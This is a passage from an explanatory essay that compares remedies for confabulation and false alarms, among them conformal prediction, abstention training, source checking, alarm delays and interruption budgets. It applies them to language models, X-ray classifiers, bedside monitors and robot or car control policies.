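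False alarms are a bigger problem for these monitors than for a classifier because a monitor checks the robot many times during each task. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second for 30 seconds, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. FAIL-Detect therefore sets its alarm threshold to cap the share of successful runs that trigger at least one alarm.

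As with bedside alarms, the share of a monitor's stops that are needless depends on the base rate of failure, which falls as engineers improve the robot. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 5% of good runs. If the robot fails in 20 of 200 runs, the monitor makes 18 justified stops and 9 needless ones. If the robot fails in only 2, the monitor makes about 2 justified stops and 10 needless ones.

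A needless stop matters little if the robot is holding a towel over a table, more if it is carrying a hot pan, and much more if the robot is a self-driving car.

### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is drivers' term for a car braking hard for no visible reason. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, many of them about sudden braking at highway speed. Complaints can't establish how often this happens, since most drivers never file one, and a driver who does may have missed something that the car detected. But they do illustrate a risk of using braking as a fallback action. Stopping for an object that might not exist is cautious unless a truck is following so closely that it could hit the car.

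The known cause of an earlier Tesla recall, in October 2021, was a software update that disrupted communication between two chips in 11,704 cars. The perception software then gave wrong speeds for other vehicles, and some cars braked or sounded collision warnings when there was no danger. The other vehicles were real and only their speeds were wrong, so the error was more like a faulty thermometer reading than an invented object.

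When a car brakes for an object that isn't there, whether anything has confabulated depends on the car's design. In many cars, one program lists the objects on the road and another chooses the action. If the first program reports a pedestrian on bare road, that comes close to confabulation, as it does for any object detector. The control policy that brakes responds correctly to that report. Other cars use one network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Its output is an amount of braking and doesn't include a report of a pedestrian, so the error is a wrong action, not a false statement.

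The reverse error, driving into a closed lane as if it were open, is usually an omission, because the software did not report the cones. Some systems also produce a map of the drivable road surface. If that map shows clear road where the cones are, the system has put specific and unsupported content there, like the MRI network that replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. It is unclear from the recall reports whether Waymo's software did this. A passenger could not have told which error occurred, since either would have taken the car between the cones.

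## Which remedies carry over from one kind of system to another

Some remedies need only a score and past cases with known answers, which engineers can gather for almost any system. Others depend on something only one kind of system has, such as claims a reader can look up or a new reading every few seconds.

### A guarantee for the X-ray classifier

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the standard version before adapting it to text.

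The hospital takes n X-rays that it did not use for training and whose diagnoses it knows. It gives each one an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right label. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the kth as its threshold, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error rate it will accept. For a new X-ray, a label goes into the set if 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

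With 19 X-rays and α = 0.1, k is 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.75. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.25. The woman's X-ray, with 0.82 for pneumonia and 0.18 for normal, gets only the label "pneumonia". An X-ray with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, and the hospital sends it to a radiologist.

The guarantee comes from ranking all 20 error scores. If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the first 18, and in all those cases the set contains the right label. A poor classifier gets the same guarantee as a good one but returns both labels more often. The number of held-out cases limits the guarantee, and 19 cases can't support a useful one above 95%.

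The guarantee is an average over all X-rays, but the hospital cares most about those with a single label, because no radiologist will read them. Suppose the classifier returns both labels for 500 of 1,000 X-rays and one label for the rest, and 100 of the single labels are wrong. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right label and the guarantee holds, even though 20% of the single labels are wrong. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, warn about this difference and instead control the error rate on the cases that the classifier decides.

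The ranking argument also fails for a knee X-ray, which does not come from the same source as the held-out chest X-rays. Conformal prediction therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, as Chow's rule does.

### When only the settings change

The guarantee can fail even when the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, so the models acted as classifiers. The study varied the temperature, which divides the raw scores before the softmax, and the precision of the network's stored numbers.

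On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the target was for the sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when the models had the same settings during calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

Changing the softmax temperature can change which options pass a fixed probability threshold. Suppose there are two options, a wrong one with a raw score of 2 and a right one with a score of 0. At a temperature of 2, the right option gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^1), or about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets 1/(1 + e^4), or about 2%. If engineers set a 25% threshold at the higher temperature, it would keep the right option there but remove it at the lower temperature.

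The damage varied between models and tests, and some mismatches made the sets contain the right answer more often than intended. One safe response is to calibrate separately under every setting and use the most permissive threshold. This preserves the guarantee for each setting included, but usually makes the sets larger. If the hospital's supplier makes the classifier faster by storing its numbers less precisely, the supplier should also recalibrate the threshold, even though neither the patients nor the training have changed.

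### Dropping doubtful claims from a text

A text generator has no list of possible answers from which to choose a set. Mohri and Hashimoto instead treat a vaguer text as a larger set. "She received an antibiotic" is true if she received amoxicillin, doxycycline or any other antibiotic. Removing a detail from a text therefore has the same effect as adding a label to the classifier's set, and removing every claim leaves a text that can't be wrong.

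Their program has GPT-4 write a text and split it into separate claims. It then generates five more texts and counts how many contain each claim. For example, "she had pneumonia" might appear in all five alternative discharge summaries, "she received amoxicillin" in three and "for two weeks" in one. If the drug is wrong, only a cut-off above three leaves a fully correct summary. The program finds the lowest safe cut-off for each held-out text and uses the kth smallest of these for new texts, as the classifier does with its error scores. It then deletes every claim in a new text whose count is below that cut-off and merges the rest.

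The program removed roughly half the claims from biographies, which raised the share of texts without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80%. In the journalist Michael Valpy's biography, it removed his date and place of birth and three award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised correctness by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar rise.

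The program mostly shortened the biographies rather than refusing to write some, which is closer to what a careful doctor would do with a doubtful summary. But the evidence comes from only 50 inputs per dataset, which the researchers checked by hand because they had found many errors in earlier labels from paid crowd-workers. With so few inputs, the share of correct texts also depended on which ones were used for calibration. It varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a hospital that aimed for 80% could easily get 71%.

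The guarantee also covers only false claims, so a discharge summary that omits a real penicillin allergy counts as correct, even though the omission could kill the patient. The remedy prevents confabulation by making the text less complete, and a person still has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method with newer models that also received a reference text. At strict targets, the filter often deleted everything. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct, so these deletions improved the score. They propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining text still answers the question.

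They then broke the assumption that held-out and new texts come from the same source. When they calibrated on GPT-4's claims but filtered Qwen3-4B's text, correctness could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. The hospital would therefore need new hand-checked summaries whenever it changed its language model.

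### Deciding whether to answer at all

A text generator can also withhold the whole answer. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, had Google's Gemini Pro give its most likely answer to a question, sampled ten more answers, and asked the model how many of them meant the same. The system answered only if this agreement score reached a threshold. They chose the lowest threshold for which

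(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

on n held-out questions. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers.

They tested this on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have gone somewhere, and TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. The last column of the table shows the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

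| Test and error limit | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |

The system stayed within its limit every time because the limit counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. On TriviaQA, the stricter limit halved the number of wrong answers because the system answered far fewer questions, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. Anyone who reads only the answers would want a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong (the last column).

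The result also depended on the score. Under the 10% limit on TriviaQA, the probability the model gave to its own answer worked better than agreement. With that score, the system declined 54.4% of questions, and about 14% of the answers it gave were wrong. On Temporal Sequences, where answers could be long, the same score made the system decline nearly twice as many questions as agreement did. Like recalibration, a conformal threshold can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

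With text, unlike X-ray labels, the method also assumes that someone can tell whether an answer matches the reference. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the language model judge this and estimated that the measured error rate could be up to five percentage points too low, so the true rate could have been about 13%, above the limit the method is supposed to guarantee.

### Extending the guarantee to alarms and actions

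The ranking argument also works for an anomaly detector, and it needs no examples of illness. Suppose the hospital takes one novelty score from each of 999 stable patients and sets the alarm threshold at the 990th lowest. A reading from another stable patient then has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. This rate doesn't measure how many sick patients the monitor misses, because none of the 999 were sick. It also applies to each reading, so a monitor that scores each patient 100 times a day would average about one false alarm per stable patient per day.

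FAIL-Detect, the robot monitor that learns from successful runs, avoids the second problem by limiting the share of whole runs that trigger an alarm. Control policies need a limit on whole runs rather than single moments because each movement changes what the robot sees next, so the moments within a run are not interchangeable. The held-out cases therefore have to be complete tasks.

KnowNo, which makes a robot ask for help when several actions remain in its prediction set, uses most of the same procedure as the classifier. But its guarantee holds only on average, so failures can cluster. A fleet that handles 99% of its trips correctly over a year could have all its failures on the same evening, which would do the most damage to traffic and overwhelm the people meant to help.

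### Training a system to abstain

Developers can train a system to abstain instead of putting a threshold on its output. For a classifier, this usually means adding a "none of these" label and training the classifier on unfamiliar images. The training loss has one term for ordinary images and one for unfamiliar images, with a weight that balances them.

An ordinary extra label can still score lower than the others far from the training data, because its raw score grows in the same way as theirs. Suppose "pneumonia" has a score of 3 and "none of these" has 2. If the input moves away from the training data until both scores are ten times as large, the gap grows to 10, and "pneumonia" gets more than 99.99% of the probability shared by the two labels. Rashid and colleagues avoid this by giving the extra label a score that grows faster.

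That repair would help a language model little, because most language models already use normalisation that keeps the raw scores within bounds. A question about an invented athlete also consists of ordinary tokens, so it isn't far from the training data in the way that a picture with its brightness multiplied by ten is.

Teaching a language model to write "I'm not sure" is the same idea as teaching a classifier to answer "none of these", but it seems to generalise better. After training on the payphone problem, Qwen3-4B also declined questions in other subjects, whereas the classifier that learned "none of these" from cups and skyscrapers failed to apply it to hamsters. The language model already had a signal of doubt to act on, which may be missing in a classifier that has never needed to distinguish a hamster from a porcupine.

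The method fails when the signal it relies on fails. Asaria and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects, compared with 32% for the most popular quarter. Training did not teach the model any of the missing facts, but it made the model decline many of the questions about obscure subjects. This removed about seven errors for every right answer lost.

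Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose a model states a confidence q and loses (1 − q)² points if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its real confidence. On its own, though, this rule would also reward a model for giving an absurd answer with a confidence of zero, since p(1 − p) is then zero too. Developers must add a reward for being right.

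Asaria and colleagues cite *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as an example of this approach. The choice of reward affects abstention. Rewarding only verifiably correct answers made the Tülu 3 models abstain less, while rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention in a 2026 experiment on reasoning models.

A control policy could have an extra output such as "stop" or "call a nurse", but its training would have to include what happens after that output. Training a classifier to answer "none of these" or a text generator to say "I'm not sure" doesn't require this.

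Another form of abstention has carried over more easily between kinds of output. Rabanser's thesis describes a method that saves copies of a network at different points in training and abstains when their predictions disagree. The thesis tests the method on labels, numerical predictions and time-series forecasts. An insulin dose is also a number, so a pump's designers might be able to use the same measure to detect when its calculation is unreliable. They would still have to decide what the pump should do in that case.

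### Checking against a source or a second sensor

Most claims in a discharge summary should have a supporting sentence in the patient's notes. A program can give the model the notes before it writes, check the finished text against them, or both. Chen and colleagues found that supplying a reference text consistently improved the initial answers. With a reference text, the small Qwen3-4B model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on biographies of obscure people.

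When checking finished biographies, a small network that judges whether one text supports another matched or beat the confidence scores of large language models. It needed an estimated one-thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b needs to process the same amount of text. This makes it practical to check every claim, even in a long summary.

The experiments assumed that the system already had a reference containing the answer. A chatbot that searches the web may find the wrong page, or one with the same mistake as its answer. Another language model had written the references for the maths problems, so they could contain errors too. The hospital is in a better position because it knows which patient's notes to use. But those notes can be wrong, and text that repeats their errors would pass the check.

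An X-ray classifier has no text in which to look up the right label, because it is supposed to find something nobody has recorded yet. The closest equivalent is independent evidence about the same patient, such as a blood test, a CT scan or a radiologist's opinion. For an alarm, it could be a second sensor, or the extra ECG leads that contradicted most false alarms for a stopped heart in the San Francisco study.

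Suppose the monitor that checks 1,000 time windows, ten of them with a real event, sounds an alarm only when a second, equally good sensor agrees. If the sensors' errors are independent, the false alarm rate drops from 10% to 1%, or from 99 false alarms to about 10, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 8% to 45%. But sensitivity also drops, from 90% to 81%, so the average number of missed events rises from 1.0 to 1.9.

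The assumption that checks are independent is the most likely to fail. Toothbrushing can disturb two sensors at once, and their agreement then means little. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues inserted false claims that a language model had designed to look plausible, language-model checkers often failed to catch them.

A control policy can also compare sensors, but it has to act even when they disagree. If a car's camera detects an obstacle and its radar does not, the car must either brake or keep going, whereas a text generator can delete a sentence that no source supports. A second source therefore improves the evidence in all four kinds of system, but it settles what to do when evidence is missing only for text.

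### Delays, personal limits and learned suppression

Hospitals can reduce alarms without building a better detector. A monitor that waits ten seconds before sounding will ignore a six-second disturbance. Hospitals can also replace a fixed range with personal limits based on the patient's usual readings. If a woman's pulse is normally 100, limits of 25% on either side are 75 and 125, whereas a fixed upper limit of 110 might set off the alarm all day.

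*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that used both measures in a hospital recovery room in Henan, China, that treats more than 60,000 patients a year after anaesthesia. The recommendations included delaying heart rhythm alarms by no more than ten seconds and setting alarm limits 20–30% above and below the patient's average. Staff also received training, prepared patients' skin better before attaching electrodes, and checked the alarm settings at the start of each shift.

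After the changes, staff reported less alarm fatigue, and bad outcomes linked to alarm management became less frequent. The project ran in the first half of 2024 and compared the same room before and after, with no control group. It also changed many things at once, so we can't tell how much the delays or the personal limits contributed. Nurses who had just spent months learning about alarm fatigue may also have answered a questionnaire about it differently.

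Whether either measure is suitable depends on what the monitor records. A delay does little harm when a pulse is slightly too fast but could be fatal when a heart has stopped. A band of 20% suits a pulse but not blood oxygen, because a patient who is normally at 96% would have to fall below 77% before the alarm sounded. Personal limits can also hide a slow decline if the monitor keeps updating the patient's normal level.

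Learned suppression goes further by predicting whether a change will matter. In *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026) trained networks on hourly records from 8,000 intensive care admissions. The best network used the previous ten hours to predict five vital signs an hour ahead. In a simulation, it sounded an alarm when it predicted a large change, such as 18 beats a minute in heart rate or four percentage points in blood oxygen.

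The false alarm rate fell from 51.6% with fixed limits to 31.8%, but sensitivity fell too, from 90.3% to 84.6%. Stricter fixed limits would also have produced fewer alarms and missed more events, so a fair test would compare both methods at the same sensitivity.

The simulation also favoured the network by counting an alarm as true only if a change as large as those thresholds followed within an hour, the kind of change the network had learned to predict. The fixed-limit alarm responds to readings that are already abnormal, so an alarm for a patient with steady but dangerously low blood pressure could count as false. The reported rates are also hard to interpret, because if they mean the share of alarms that were false, they don't match the paper's F1 scores, which combine that share with sensitivity and imply 62% and 34%.

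The network was least accurate for the sickest patients, for whom a suppressed alarm would be most dangerous. Its typical error for them was 27% above average. The study is reasonable evidence that trends contain information that fixed limits ignore, but it used hourly averages, so it can't show what would happen to bedside alarms that have to sound within seconds.

### A budget for interruptions

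These measures are designed around a nurse's limited attention, which suggests limiting how often each system can interrupt people. A hospital could decide how many alarms a nurse can answer properly in an hour and design the monitors to reserve those alarms for the most serious cases. Alarms for a stopped heart would have to be exempt from the limit.

Ndaoud and colleagues analyse classifiers that can pass only a fixed share of cases to people for review. If the scores of healthy and ill patients follow bell curves centred two standard deviations below and above zero, a classifier that decides every case is wrong 2.3% of the time. Passing the 4% of cases nearest zero to a person lowers the error rate on the rest to 1%. When the curves are centred only half a standard deviation from zero, passing on the same share lowers the error rate only from 30.9% to 30.1%. Reviewing a small share of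 cases is therefore most useful when few cases are difficult and the system can identify them.

A budget suits warnings in a chatbot's answers. An answer with 50 claims could carry warnings on only the five most doubtful, which would help the reader if the model ranks its claims well. A budget suits refusals less well. If 30% of questions have no answer and the chatbot may decline only 10%, it must invent answers to at least 20%.

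For an agent that asks permission before risky steps, a limit on requests could stop users from approving everything without reading. An agent has an advantage over a bedside monitor because it can often combine several requests into one and wait. But a limit of five requests is dangerous if the harmful step ranks sixth. If the agent has no requests left, it should skip that step rather than treat it as approved.

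A fixed budget is also least suitable on an unusual day. During the blackout, limiting requests from Waymo's cars would have shortened the queue for remote help, but any car that got no reply would still have been stopped in a junction. For a control policy, the budget works only if the system has an acceptable fallback for the requests it removes.

### The remedies compared

In the table, "no evidence" means that the case for using a remedy in that kind of system rests on argument or on results from other systems.

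| Remedy | Text generator | Classifier | Anomaly detector | Control policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on costs | Works with changes: needs a separate score or training | Works | Works | Works with changes: costs vary from moment to moment |
| Conformal prediction | Works with changes: drops claims or whole answers | Works | Works with changes: limits false alarms, not missed events | Works with changes: uses whole tasks and needs someone to answer |
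| Training to abstain | Works, except for confident errors | Works with changes: needs examples similar to the unfamiliar inputs | No evidence | No evidence |
| Disagreement between answers or networks | Works, except for errors that the model repeats | Works | No evidence for alarms | No evidence |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Works with changes: detects unknown names better than wrong facts | Works with changes: weak on inputs that resemble the training data | Does not apply: already the detector's main task | Works with changes: needs a fallback action |
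| Check against a source or second sensor | Works if the source is right and relevant | No evidence for an automatic check | No evidence for an automatic check, though other ECG leads often exposed false alarms | No evidence |
| Alarm delays and personal limits | Does not apply | Does not apply | Works, on weak evidence | No evidence |
| Learned alarm suppression | Does not apply | Does not apply | No evidence from real wards; fewer false alarms but more missed events in simulation | No evidence |
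| Budget for interruptions | No evidence | Works if the hard cases are few | No evidence | No evidence |
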